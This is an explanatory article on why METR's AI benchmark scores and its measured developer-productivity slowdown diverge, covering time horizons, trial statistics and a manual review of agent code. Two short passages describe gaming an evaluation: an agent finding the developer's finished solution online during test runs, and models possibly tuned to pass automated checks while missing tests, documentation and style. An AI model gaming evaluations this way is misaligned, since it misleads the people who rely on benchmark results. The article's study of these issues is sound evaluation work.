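# Comparing AI benchmark scores with measured productivity gains on the same tasks

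## What do benchmark scores and productivity gains measure?

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. The score is usually the share of tasks that a system completes. In a productivity study, researchers measure how fast people work, or how much they produce, with and without AI. The two kinds of measurement can give conflicting results, as they did in early 2025.

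METR, a research nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published both a benchmark result and a productivity result in 2025. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then one of the strongest models, would succeed about half the time on software tasks that take a skilled person an hour. A few months later, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) found that experienced developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they could use AI, mostly Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. Many of those tasks also took about an hour. METR's *Research Update* (2025) compared the two results and suggested that part of the gap came from how benchmarks grade work. Other possible explanations are that the studies involved different tasks and people, and that one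 tested an AI system by itself while the other timed people who could use AI as a tool.

### Benchmarks, agents and graders

An agent is an AI model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a code editor and a terminal. A program called a scaffold gives the model these tools and feeds back what they return. When the agent stops, a program called a grader, usually a set of tests, marks the solution right or wrong without human review.

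SWE-bench Verified is a widely used software benchmark built from tasks in large open-source projects such as matplotlib and Django. Its makers kept the tasks that were well specified and that a program could check. The agent edits the project's code, and the grader then runs tests written by the programmer who made the original change. METR wrote in August 2025 that the best models scored around 70–75%, but thought it unlikely that agents could fully resolve 75% of real changes of the same sort. Tests are quick to run and easy to reuse, but they don't help much in judging documentation, because it is free-form prose.

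In an ordinary software project, a developer who has fixed a bug submits a pull request, a proposed code change that a person must accept, or merge, before it becomes part of the project. Another developer typically reviews it and suggests revisions, which the first developer then makes. Becker and colleagues counted the time developers spent both before and after this review.

### The time horizon

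A percentage score depends on how hard the tasks are, so 70% on one benchmark and 70% on another may reflect very different abilities. Kwa and colleagues proposed measuring a model's time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take to do the tasks that the model completes 50% of the time.

The researchers first timed professionals on most of the 170 tasks, which ranged from one-second choices to projects of around 30 hours. The professionals worked in software, machine learning and cybersecurity and had about five years of experience on average. For most tasks, the researchers defined the task's length as the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times. If two people succeed in 40 and 90 minutes, the task counts as 60 minutes long, the square root of 40 × 90. Next, each agent attempted each task about eight times, and an automated grader scored every run. For tasks scored on a sliding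 scale, the researchers set a threshold at human-level performance so that each run counted as a success or a failure.

Then they fitted a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from near 1 to near 0 as tasks get longer. Write *t* for the human time on a task, and *h* and *β* for the two numbers that the fit has to find. The predicted chance of success is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β · (log₂ h − log₂ t)))

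When *t* equals *h*, the exponent is zero and *p* is one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The slope *β* determines how quickly *p* falls as tasks get longer.

For a hypothetical agent with *h* = 60 minutes and *β* = 0.6, each doubling of task length multiplies the odds of failure by e^0.6, or about 1.8. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives roughly 0.6 as the average slope for METR's own tasks.

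| Human time on the task | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 77% |
| 30 minutes | 65% |
| 60 minutes | 50% |
| 2 hours | 35% |
| 4 hours | 23% |

The same curve crosses 80% success at about 12 minutes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed a similar drop, from 59 minutes at 50% success to about 15 minutes at 80%.

The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long an agent can run on its own. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Success also varies among tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon does not mean even odds on every two-hour task. In METR's example, a GPT-5 agent had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it succeeded every time on around a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.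 Horizons also depend on the kind of task. In a note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) puts them 40 to 100 times lower for visual computer use than for software.

Horizons have grown quickly since 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities are also getting harder to measure. Critics dispute the curve used to estimate horizons. *How to game the METR plot* notes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on almost 60% of one- to two-hour tasks, more than its 59-minute horizon implies. The horizon was low because the model failed every two- to four-hour task, which pulled the fitted curve down.

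### Uplift and the speed ratio

Uplift is the change in a person's productivity that comes from having AI, or from having one model instead of another. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) collects several conflicting uses of the word. Researchers at RAND, a policy institute, count any gain in human performance from access to AI. The UK AI Safety Institute means the help AI might give to people who want to do harm. OpenAI rarely uses the term, and when it does, it means the change in a model's own performance from one version to the next, which would make uplift a difference between two benchmark scores.

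Researchers usually measure uplift in people with a randomized trial, which assigns AI to people or tasks at random so that any other differences between the groups are due to chance. Researchers can also compare two models. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants worked with one of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of active human time to match the performance the others reached in eight. Active human time is the time a person spends working on a task, excluding time when only the AI is running.

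Researchers mostly give results as percentages, and these are easy to confuse. METR (2026), reporting on a second trial with developers, wrote of a "speedup of -18%" and meant that tasks took 18% less time with AI. Becker and colleagues concede in a footnote that "speedup" properly refers to a rate, while their own figure is a change in time. Two definitions remove the doubt:

change in completion time = (time with AI ÷ time without AI) − 1

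speed ratio = time without AI ÷ time with AI

A negative change in time means the task took less time. A speed ratio above 1 is a speedup, and one below 1 is a slowdown. The speed ratio equals 1 ÷ (1 + change in time), so a task that takes 19% longer has a ratio of 1 ÷ 1.19 = 0.84, and one that takes 18% less time has a ratio of 1 ÷ 0.82 = 1.22.

| Trial | Change in completion time | Speed ratio |
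|---|---|---|
| METR, early 2025 | +19% (+2% to +39%) | 0.84 (0.72 to 0.98) |
| METR, from August 2025, returning developers | −18% (−38% to +9%) | 1.22 (0.92 to 1.61) |

The ranges in parentheses are 95% confidence intervals. If researchers repeated a study many times and computed a range each time, about 95% of the ranges would contain the true value. If a range includes no change (0%, or a ratio of 1), the result doesn't show whether AI sped people up or slowed them down.

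The interval for the early-2025 trial narrowly excludes "no change", and the interval for the later one includes it. An interval accounts only for chance, however, and METR considers the later estimate unreliable because some developers stayed away, not wanting to work without AI. Time horizons also have intervals, which can be very wide. METR gives Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes.

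Converting between speed ratios and percentage changes in time is safe for a study's overall estimate but not for averages of individual task results. Suppose two tasks originally took equal time, and AI halves the time on one and doubles it on the other. The speed ratios are 2 and 0.5, and their average of 1.25 looks like a speedup. The changes in time are −50% and +100%, and their average of +25% is a slowdown. Total time rises by 25%, so the average of the ratios is misleading here.

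When a study compares two models, the time with the older model replaces the time without AI in the speed ratio. In the Fable 5 study, the ratio is 8 ÷ 4.4, or 1.8. This is the gain over another AI model. The gain over using no AI could be larger or smaller.

### What a study can match

Many things can cause a gap between a benchmark score and a measured productivity gain. Researchers rule out some of them by using the same tasks, people, models or standard of acceptance for both.

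Matched tasks are the same in both measurements or come from the same source. Benchmark tasks are usually self-contained and clearly specified, while work in the middle of a large project often is not. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 signs of "messiness", such as a scarce resource or a need to coordinate in real time. Each additional sign lowered success by about 8% beyond what task length would predict. If an agent scores well on the same tasks that people do with AI, easier benchmark tasks cannot explain a gap between the score and the productivity gain. METR scored an agent on 18 tasks from its developer trial to make this comparison.

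Differences between people can be even larger than differences between tasks. Kwa and colleagues had outside contractors work on five issues (bug reports or feature requests) from METR's own code, and the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. For a job that a maintainer finishes in 20 minutes, the curve for the invented agent above predicts a 72% chance of success. If a contractor needs 100 minutes for the same job, using the contractor's time lowers the prediction to 39%. The real agents' results fitted the contractors' times and fell short of what the maintainers' times predicted. So the "skilled human" behind a time horizon is someone like a new hire, whereas the developers in the 2025 trial had worked on their projects for five years on average. They were already faster, so AI had less time to save them. Only a comparison that uses people with the same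 skill and knowledge of the project can rule out this explanation.

A benchmark score and a productivity result for the same model may not be comparable, because the scaffold and computing budget also affect performance. Becker (2025), in *Why Agent Hype can fall short of reality*, points out that METR puts considerable effort and computation into getting strong results from a model. Most trial participants used the code editor Cursor, which may not have drawn out the same abilities at the time. Unless the whole setup matches, the benchmark may have tested a stronger system than the one people used.

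Matching also matters when asking whether a better model brings a bigger gain. *How can we assess human-agent interactions?* (2025) compared changes in users' ratings with changes in scores on seven benchmarks when researchers swapped the model inside a software agent. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4 Sonnet, the two sets of changes had a moderate positive correlation, so ratings followed the benchmarks only in part. Ratings are also a weaker measure of productivity than time saved.

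Whether a task counts as finished depends on the standard for accepting the work. On METR's 18 tasks, an agent passed the human-written tests in 38% of runs, but researchers who reviewed a sample of its work by hand found nothing that a project could merge as it stood. The gap persists with newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real work tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the group's standard for an employee, including the two at the top of its capabilities index. If researchers apply the same standard to the benchmark and the productivity measurement, a model cannot score points for work that a person would still have to repair.

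### An agent alone and a person with AI

Even with all four matched, the success rate of an agent working alone and the speed of a person working with it are different quantities. Suppose a developer takes 60 minutes to finish a task unaided, and an agent working alone scores 50% on it. With the agent, the developer spends 5 minutes writing instructions, 10 waiting for it to run, and 10 checking the result. In half the cases the work is good, and the developer is done after 25 minutes. In the other half, the developer discards it and does the task by hand, finishing after 85 minutes. The average is 55 minutes, a speed ratio of 1.09.

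If the agent's code is harder to read and checking takes 20 minutes, the average rises to 65 minutes and the ratio falls to 0.92, although the agent still scores 50%. METR therefore holds that nobody can convert a time horizon into a research speedup without measuring how long people spend prompting, waiting, checking and writing code themselves.

Some studies score these arrangements separately. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested people alone, AI alone and people with AI on the same questions. On a subset of 122 questions, people with the most effective form of assistance answered 38.3% correctly and the AI alone 37.7%, so the person added very little to the AI's accuracy. *Workspace-Bench 1.0* (2026), a benchmark of office tasks, found a much clearer difference, with 20 experts who were free to use agents doing significantly better than agents working alone.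 That difference shows how much the experts added to the agents' performance. Measuring uplift, which is how much the agents added to the experts' performance, requires knowing how the experts do without agents.

Tasks also depend on one another. Becker imagines a person who can do both task A and task B, and an AI that does A faster but cannot do B. If B requires knowing how the code for A works, a person who hands A to the AI must work out what it did before doing B, and doing both by hand may be quicker.

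## What did the first trial with experienced developers find?

From February to June 2025, METR timed 16 experienced developers on 246 tasks from their own open-source projects. For each task, METR randomly decided whether the developer could use AI. The developers expected AI to save them time and afterwards believed that it had, but tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed.

The projects included scikit-learn, a machine learning library, and a compiler for the programming language Haskell. On average, they were 10 years old and had 1.1 million lines of code. The developers had typically worked as software engineers for over a decade and had made about 1,500 changes each to their projects. Becker and colleagues selected about 20 developers with substantial experience on their projects from 51 people who filled in an interest survey. Several of those selected dropped out early. METR also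 stopped collecting work from three developers, two because their projects had paused and one because of widespread cheating, and left their tasks out of the results.

### One task from start to finish

One task was to fix a bug in stdlib, a JavaScript library with a function that splits text into sentences. Given "HAPPY BIRTHDAY!!!", the function returned three sentences, one for each exclamation mark. The developer who listed the task forecast that it would take an hour without AI and 45 minutes with it. METR also asked developers to rate how familiar each task was and how much documentation they would need to look up.

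METR then assigned the task by a simulated coin flip. The result was "no AI", which ruled out chatbots, agents and AI autocomplete but not search engines. On tasks where METR allowed AI, developers could choose any tool, or none if they thought it wouldn't help. Most used Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. METR paid for Cursor subscriptions and trained each developer in a half-hour call to use Cursor's agent.

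The developer recorded the screen while working, submitted a pull request, and reported spending 24 minutes before review and none after it. These times include only active work, not time spent waiting for a reviewer. METR paid $150 an hour, or $60 for those 24 minutes. It chose hourly pay because a bonus for each finished task might have led developers to split up their work or lower their standards.

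In METR's trial, developers defined each task before they knew whether they could use AI on it, so that knowledge could not affect how they defined the task. Earlier field studies counted lines of code or pull requests. Both can rise without anyone getting more done, because AI may write longer code for the same result and developers may divide the same work into more pieces.

### How METR estimated the effect

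No developer did the same task both with and without AI, so METR compared different tasks. Developers completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without. The average time was 34% longer in the AI group, but the tasks in that group were, by chance, slightly harder. Developers had forecast that those tasks would take 116 minutes without AI, compared with 106 minutes for the tasks in the other group.

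METR adjusted for difficulty with a regression, a method that estimates the effect of one factor while holding others fixed. Write *T* for the time a task took and *F* for the developer's forecast of the time without AI. *AI* is 1 if METR allowed AI and 0 if it did not:

log T = α + β · AI + δ · log F + ε

The regression finds the values of α, β and δ that best fit the data, and ε is the variation they leave unexplained. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so β represents the same percentage change for short and long tasks. If two tasks have the same forecast and only one allows AI, the predicted time with AI is e^β times the predicted time without it. METR's 19% increase in time corresponds to a β of about 0.174, since e^0.174 = 1.19.

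The interval comes from the standard error of β, about 0.079, which measures how much the estimate would vary by chance. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives a range for β of 0.019 to 0.329, which converts to +2% to +39%.

This works even if the forecasts are inaccurate, as long as they are higher for harder tasks. They generally were, with a correlation between forecast and actual times of 0.59 without AI and 0.64 with it, where 1 would be perfect. Developers also made the forecasts before the coin flip, so the assignment could not influence them.

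### The gap between actual and perceived speed

METR asked the developers for a second estimate after the study and asked outside experts to predict the result while the trial was still running. The experts read a description of the trial's design and could earn up to $50, or in some cases $100, for an accurate prediction.

| | Change in completion time | Time for a task that takes 60 minutes without AI |
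|---|---|---|
| Measured result | +19% | 71 minutes |
| Developers' forecast | −24% | 46 minutes |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% | 48 minutes |
| 34 economics experts | −39% | 37 minutes |
| 54 machine learning experts | −38% | 37 minutes |

The experts disagreed widely. Economists' forecasts ranged from 80% less time to 82% more, and machine learning experts' forecasts ranged from 89% less time to no change.

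The estimate that developers gave afterwards is harder to explain, because METR calculated the slowdown from times the developers themselves had reported. In *The great developer speed-up, with Joel Becker of METR*, a podcast interview with one of the trial's lead authors, McKenzie suggested that programmers lose track of time when they concentrate deeply. Becker replied that these developers were unusually well placed to judge, since they had written down a forecast, a time and notes for each task. But they had no direct comparison, because they never saw how long an AI-assisted task would have taken them without AI.

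Although the developers were wrong about AI's overall effect, they were partly right about which tasks suited it. AI did not slow them down on the third of tasks where they forecast the largest time savings, and the slowdown grew as the forecast savings shrank.

METR (2025) considers the misjudgment a more robust finding than the slowdown. The interval for the slowdown almost reaches zero, but even its lower end, +2%, is 22 percentage points from what developers believed. METR considered making the misjudgment its headline but decided this would play down a slowdown it was confident it had measured correctly. Becker told McKenzie that the trial was too small to show that people are always too optimistic. He thinks it does show that their reports are unreliable, including AI researchers' reports of how much AI speeds up their own work.

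### How developers spent their time

METR had people watch 128 of the screen recordings, 143 hours in all, and label what the developer was doing to within about 10 seconds. It then dropped recordings that showed cheating, had long broken stretches, or differed in length by more than 20% from the time the developer reported. That left 74 recordings totaling 84 hours.

When they could use AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting for output and checking it. They were also idle somewhat more. Reviewing and cleaning up the AI's work took about 9% of their time, and waiting took about 4%. These shares may not hold for the whole trial, because METR labeled shorter recordings first and many developers didn't record small changes after review.

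One participant, the only active maintainer of jsdom, later published an account of the work. The jsdom project reproduces much of a web browser in JavaScript and has about a million lines of code. The maintainer spent 31 hours over a month of weekends on 19 tasks, nine with AI and ten without.

Much of the AI work was writing many similar tests. Cursor's agent had many examples in neighboring folders but did not follow the project's style, so the maintainer had to check its work and rewrite the prompt repeatedly. Eventually the agent would produce three or four good tests in a row and then go wrong in some odd way, and the maintainer would have to start a new session. Another model did not follow the published web standard and kept adding a constant that the standard does not contain.

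The test-writing task took 4 hours 20 minutes, against a forecast of one hour. Another AI task, speeding up a slow test suite, took over four hours, against a forecast of 30 minutes. Single tasks prove little, since some of the maintainer's forecasts for work without AI were also far off, in both directions. But the account suggests why AI could feel faster than it was. The maintainer found that getting the agent to do repetitive work was like a game, and more fun than typing nearly identical code. On tasks without AI, the maintainer sat down and wrote code, and the running screen recorder discouraged distractions.

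### Possible causes of the slowdown

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes. They found evidence for five, evidence against six and no clear answer on the other ten. They call this analysis speculative, because dividing 246 tasks into smaller groups leaves too few in each to separate real differences from chance.

The most direct evidence for a cause points to the AI's low reliability. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the changes Cursor generated. All of them said they had to modify AI code, and 56% said they often made major changes. One spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI before discarding everything and doing it by hand.

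The developers' expertise also seems to have mattered. They slowed down more on familiar tasks and on those that needed little documentation. AI could help a great deal on unfamiliar tasks. One developer who was new to Git hooks (scripts that run automatically when someone saves changes to a project) thought the task would have taken three more hours without AI.

Two other likely causes involve the projects. Developers said that AI did worse in large, complicated code, where it sometimes made stray edits that they had to find and undo. They also relied on unwritten knowledge, such as why an odd-looking line had to stay so that older programs would keep working. The evidence for both causes is mostly what developers said. Earlier research also fits these explanations, though the tools and people differed too. Peng and colleagues reported a 56% speedup in a 2023 trial of the coding assistant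 GitHub Copilot, in which developers wrote a simple web server from scratch.

The fifth likely cause is that developers were over-optimistic about AI, which explains why the other causes could add up to a slowdown. Developers were free to stop using AI whenever it wasn't helping, so if they had judged its effect correctly, they should have been no slower than without it.

METR used the recordings and some alternative calculations to test the six causes that it considers unlikely:

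- **An unfamiliar editor.** Developers who used similar editors with and without AI still took 24% longer with it.
- **Breaking the rules, or not using AI.** Developers used AI in about 84% of the labeled recordings where they could. They used it in 3 of 54 where they could not.
- **Unfinished tasks.** Developers left 13 assigned tasks undone, split almost evenly between the two groups. Those who left none undone took 21% longer with AI.
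- **Errors in the reported times.** On tasks with recordings, the slowdown was 25% by the length of the recordings and 24% by the developers' reports. For 27 tasks that nobody had reviewed by the end of the study, METR had to fill in the time spent after review. Extreme assumptions about that time gave slowdowns of 14% and 23%.
- **The choice of regression.** Other versions gave similar results, including one that allowed for differences in speed between developers.
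- **Outdated models.** Most developers used models that were among the best available at the time.

The evidence on the remaining ten was mixed or too thin:

| Possible cause | What METR observed |
|---|---|
| The study led developers to overuse AI | Some said so, but they slowed down about as much as the others |
| The tasks were not typical | Developers called them normal work, but smaller than average |
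| AI led developers to do more on each task | They wrote 47% more code relative to the forecast time, which could be chance; those who reported doing extra work slowed down less |
| Developers chose the order of their tasks | None described a pattern that would bias the result, but METR could not see all their work |
| Heavy AI users stayed away | Nobody raised this during recruitment; one participant later said they would be unlikely to join another such study |
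| Developers traded speed for ease | Some found AI less effort, and 69% kept using Cursor afterwards |
| AI-assisted pull requests needed more repair | Developers spent 15 minutes on them after review, against 9 without AI, which could be chance |
| Developers were poor at using AI | Earlier experience with Cursor made no clear difference |
| AI output was slow to arrive | Waiting took about 4% of the time |
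| The tools did not get the best out of the models | Developers typically had the models generate little text; running many attempts and choosing the best might have worked better |

### How far the result can be trusted

The sample of 16 developers is small, although METR estimates that AI slowed down 12 of them. Tasks done by the same person tend to be similar, so 246 tasks from 16 people provide less information than 246 tasks from different people. METR's main interval does not account for this. In a revised version of the paper, Becker and colleagues added intervals that do, and most were similar to the original. One method gave a somewhat wider interval by repeatedly drawing a new random set of developers from the 16, then a random set of each one's tasks, and recalculating the effect. The main interval starts at +2%, so it would not have to widen much to include no change.

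The computer scientist Ben Recht doubts that the intervals mean much. Recht (2025), in *Are developers finally out of a job*, argues that one task can affect the next. Developers get tired and get better at using a new tool, and they chose the order of their tasks after learning which ones allowed AI. The regression treats each task's unexplained variation as independent of the rest, so its estimates may be less precise than they appear. Recht would have preferred a plain summary of the times in each group and asked METR to release the data.

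METR has since published the full dataset. The plain comparison shows a 34% slowdown and the regression shows 19%, so the regression did not create the effect. METR also checked for learning by leaving out up to the first eight AI tasks each developer did, and the slowdown stayed about the same. METR cannot rule out that the order of tasks made some difference. Recht himself accepts the broader lesson that people are far too optimistic about how much time AI will save.

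Another objection is that the developers needed more practice. Only 44% had used Cursor before the study. The slowdown did not shrink over the first 50 hours of use, but the one developer with more experience than that seemed to be roughly 25% faster with AI. After the paper came out, a second developer told METR that they had misreported their experience and had used Cursor for more than 100 hours. AI had slowed this developer down, and the estimated speedup for the two together is about zero. Two people are too few to show whether long practice helps. The jsdom maintainer, who was new to agents like Cursor's, thought they were easy to learn and did not blame inexperience for the slowdown.

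The result may not apply to other developers, because most software work does not involve experts maintaining large, old projects with strict standards. Becker and colleagues say AI may well speed people up on small new projects or in code they don't know. Developers in the trial also mostly used AI as an assistant on one task at a time, so the result may not hold for people who run several agents in parallel.

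A later reanalysis by someone outside METR tried to put a number on this uncertainty. It starts from the idea that trials of the same treatment give different results even when each is very large, because the people, tasks and methods differ:

measured effect = average effect across trials + this trial's difference from the average + chance error

METR's interval covers only the last part. A single trial cannot show how much results vary between trials, so the reanalysis used estimates from collections of medical and economic trials. On the logarithmic scale that METR used, the standard deviation between trials was typically 0.22 in medicine and 0.31 in economics, both much larger than METR's standard error of 0.079.

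Variation between trials makes the slowdown less certain. If the standard deviation between trials is 0.25, the combined uncertainty about the average effect is √(0.079² + 0.25²), or about 0.26, compared with a measured effect of 0.174. Assuming bell-shaped errors and no earlier evidence either way, this rough calculation gives about a 75% chance that AI slows developers down on average across such trials. If trials did not differ at all, the chance would be about 99%. The reanalysis used a fuller model and put the chance between 66% and 79%, depending on its assumptions. Under one set of assumptions, based on economic trials, a new trial could find anything from AI making tasks 2.4 times faster to AI making them take 2.8 times as long.

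The width of that range comes from the borrowed data, but trials of AI tools may vary more or less than trials in medicine or economics. The estimate for METR's own trial hardly changed, so the evidence of a slowdown among these 16 developers is about as strong as before. However, the reanalysis greatly weakens the case for expecting a slowdown elsewhere, even with the same models.

Those models are long out of date. Developers did most of the tasks in February and March 2025, when agents inside code editors were still new. By February 2026, METR thought AI was probably helping developers more than it had a year earlier, but it could not reliably measure how much more when it repeated the trial.

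## How did an AI agent do on tasks from that trial?

In August 2025, METR gave an AI agent 18 of the trial's tasks. The agent used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the main models in the trial, and had no human help. It passed the original developers' tests in 38% of its runs, but when researchers reviewed 15 of its solutions by hand, none was ready to merge.

### The tasks and the agent

Fifteen tasks came from stdlib, which has 8 million lines of code, and three came from Hypothesis, a Python testing library with 100,000 lines. Developers had spent between 20 minutes and four hours on each task, with an average of 1.3 hours, compared with two hours for the whole trial. METR used only tasks for which the developer had written tests, and it started with the shortest. Even so, the developers' own solutions averaged over 500 changed lines, according to METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not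 Be Merged into Main* (2026).

For each task, METR restored the project to its state just before the developer's change and installed the software it needed. The researchers read all 18 task descriptions and judged that none required private knowledge, since both projects hold their discussions in public. The agent could search and edit files, run commands and use the internet. METR told it to solve the task, test the solution, run any formatting checks the project had, and submit a pull request, but did not mention documentation.

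In several runs, the agent found the developer's finished solution online. METR excluded those runs, checked all the remaining runs on the same tasks, and excluded a few more. The agent never saw the developers' tests, so it could not tailor its code to them.

### Two ways of grading

The automated grader ran the tests the original developer had written, and a run succeeded only if it passed all of them. The success rate was 38%, give or take 19 percentage points.

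METR picked one run per task at random for manual review, but did not have time to review three of the tasks, which left 15 solutions. The reviewers compared each one with the developer's own solution and looked for five kinds of problem. A solution counted as mergeable only if it had none of them. Four of the 15 had passed the tests.

| Problem | Solutions that failed the tests | Solutions that passed the tests |
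|---|---|---|
| Core functionality missing or wrong | 11 of 11 | 1 of 4 |
| Too few tests written | 10 of 11 | 4 of 4 |
| Documentation missing or below standard | 8 of 9 | 3 of 4 |
| Errors in formatting, style or data types | 8 of 11 | 3 of 4 |
| Other poor quality, such as code that is long-winded or hard to maintain | 7 of 11 | 2 of 4 |

The documentation row leaves out two tasks that needed no documentation. Every solution had at least three kinds of problem, and three solutions had all five. Many of these problems would be easy to fix individually, for instance by telling the agent it had forgotten the documentation. But the agent had only one attempt, and one remaining problem was enough to make a solution unmergeable.

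Apart from core functionality, the problems were about as common in solutions that passed the tests as in those that failed. Only four solutions passed, which is too few to detect a modest difference, but the table shows no link between passing the tests and better documentation or style.

The reviewers also estimated how long a person would need to make each solution mergeable. The average was 42 minutes overall and 26 minutes for the four solutions that passed the tests, which implies about 48 minutes for the other 11. The 26-minute average is a third of the average time that developers had spent on the tasks. METR describes the reviewers' estimates as very rough.

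### Three of the agent's solutions

One stdlib task was to write a function that extracts part of a text, counting characters as a reader sees them, which programmers call grapheme clusters. A family emoji looks like one character, but a computer stores it as several characters joined together, and JavaScript's built-in function can split them apart. For a text made up of tulip, pizza and pointing hand emoji, the new function should return the pizza when asked for the second character.

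The developer had written 26 tests for ten kinds of input, including Hindi and Chinese text, emoji with skin tones, and positions counted from the end. The agent's function passed them all. It listed every boundary between characters and then cut the text at the two it needed, while the developer's function moved through the text and collected the characters it needed. METR judged that the two functions did the same thing.

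The reviewers still found problems of all four other kinds. The agent had written its own code to count characters, though stdlib already had a function for that, and had added unnecessary checks on the inputs. Its tests and documentation were inadequate, and its code had formatting errors. Fixing the solution would take an estimated 15 minutes, the shortest time for any solution that passed.

On a Hypothesis task, the agent failed the tests but came close. The task was to support type aliases, which are alternative names for types of data. The agent's code simply used the type behind the alias. The developer's code first checked whether the user had set up special handling for the alias, and the agent's solution failed the tests for this feature. The estimated repair time was 20 minutes, less than the average for solutions that passed, but the automated grader counted it as a complete failure.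 The agent also wrote too few tests, although a maintainer's comment in the task description named the file where new ones should go.

Another stdlib task was to write a function that runs a given operation on each item in a list. The agent's version then returned the list, while the developer's returned nothing. Neither the instructions nor the tests specified what the function should return, so the difference did not affect the agent's score.

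Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI points out that developers write the tests in a pull request to check one particular change, so the tests may reject other valid solutions. A benchmark that uses such tests could underestimate an agent. The manual review found no sign of this, because all 11 solutions that failed the tests also had faults in their core functionality.

### Were the trial's tasks unusually hard for AI?

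The agent's 38% success rate is close to what the model's time horizon predicts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizons of 59 minutes at 50% success and about 15 minutes at 80% give a curve that predicts 43% success on a 78-minute task. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) cites horizons of 55 and 20 minutes for the same model, which give 38%. The result therefore gives little support to the idea that the benchmark and the trial conflict because the trial's tasks were much harder for AI than benchmark tasks. That would have been the simplest explanation if the agent had passed almost none of the tests.

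The close match is partly luck. The interval around the agent's score runs from 19% to 57%, and the first of those curves predicts success rates in that range for tasks that take anywhere from 45 minutes to four hours. So the result rules out a very large difference in difficulty, but not a moderate one.

The comparison also mixes newcomers' times on the benchmark with experienced developers' times in the trial. METR suggested in a footnote that this should make the trial's tasks easier than benchmark tasks of the same length. The contractor comparison by Kwa and colleagues suggests they should be harder, because the agents' success rate was in line with what the contractors' much longer times would predict. If contractors needed five times as long as the developers for the trial's tasks, they would average 6.5 hours, and the curve would predict only 13% success.

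The agent did much better than that. One possible reason is that the contractors' disadvantage shrinks on longer tasks. Kwa and colleagues measured it on tasks that took maintainers 5 to 20 minutes, and the contractors probably spent much of their extra time learning the code, which they would need to do only once. The 18 tasks may also have been clearer than most. Either way, the agent's test score is not evidence that these tasks were unusually hard for it.

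### Explanations for the gap

The test score is therefore evidence against the idea that AI scored well on benchmarks only because benchmark tasks are neater than real ones. It does not rule the idea out, because METR chose tasks with many good tests, and tasks that are easy to test are often clearly defined. Messiness could still have mattered more in the rest of the trial.

The study most strongly supports the explanation that automated graders ignore part of the work. Developers in the trial had to meet their projects' standards for tests, documentation and style before merging code. The agent often got the core functionality right but never met all of those standards. Training may contribute to this, because AI companies often reward models for solutions that pass automated checks, and the models may improve most at what those checks cover. METR notes that any task a program can grade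 can also be used for training, which makes it hard to build a benchmark that does not overestimate performance on real work.

Another explanation is that AI must be much more reliable to save time than to score well on a benchmark. Becker suggests that it might have to be right 95–99% of the time before developers could accept its work without careful checking. Nobody has measured this threshold, but if AI is right 50% or even 80% of the time, a developer still has to inspect everything because the faulty solutions are not marked. Three quarters of the developers in the trial said they read every line of AI-generated code. The agent's results fit this explanation because even the solutions that passed needed repairs, but the researchers did not measure how long it takes to find the faults.

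The gap could also exist because benchmark researchers get more out of a model than people do with an everyday tool such as Cursor. The August study provides some evidence against this. METR used a basic scaffold, did not run many attempts in parallel, and spent only a few hours on the instructions. The agent's test score was still similar to the model's benchmark results, so an elaborate setup was apparently not necessary. It is unknown how Cursor's own agent would have scored on the same tasks.

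Other explanations concern the people in the trial, and the agent's runs cannot test them because it worked alone. The developers knew their projects well, which made them fast without AI. They may have lost time between steps working out what the AI had done, or used AI on tasks where it did not help. The trial's design may also have exaggerated the slowdown. For example, hourly pay gives people less reason to hurry, although Becker saw no convincing sign of this in the screen recordings.

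Several of these explanations can be true at once. Incomplete solutions alone would not cause a slowdown, because repairing one in 26 minutes is faster than spending 78 minutes on the task. The outcome also depends on the time spent on prompting, waiting, checking and failed attempts. After a larger review of AI-written code in 2026, METR concluded only that the difference between automated and human grading perhaps makes the slowdown slightly less surprising.

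### Limits of the study

The sample is small, and METR warned readers not to take the exact figures too seriously. The agent might still produce mergeable solutions sometimes, even though none of these 15 was mergeable. If 10% of its solutions were mergeable, a sample of 15 would contain none about one time in five. METR's original chart mistakenly showed an interval of zero to zero for this result, and the researchers replaced the chart.

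There is even less evidence about solutions that pass the tests. If half of them were mergeable, there would still be a one in 16 chance that none of four would be. Maintainers in the 2026 review would have merged roughly half of the passing solutions, after an adjustment for inconsistent judgments. But that review's tasks were much smaller, with about 17 changed lines on average.

The reviewers were METR's own researchers rather than the projects' maintainers, and they knew that an AI had written the code. They did not grade the developers' solutions this way, so the study does not show how often human work would have failed the same review. Knowledge of a project can affect such judgments. When Kwa and colleagues had several people score the same solutions to issues in METR's code, the maintainers' scores agreed closely, with correlations of 88–91%, compared with only 50–60% for outside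 contractors.

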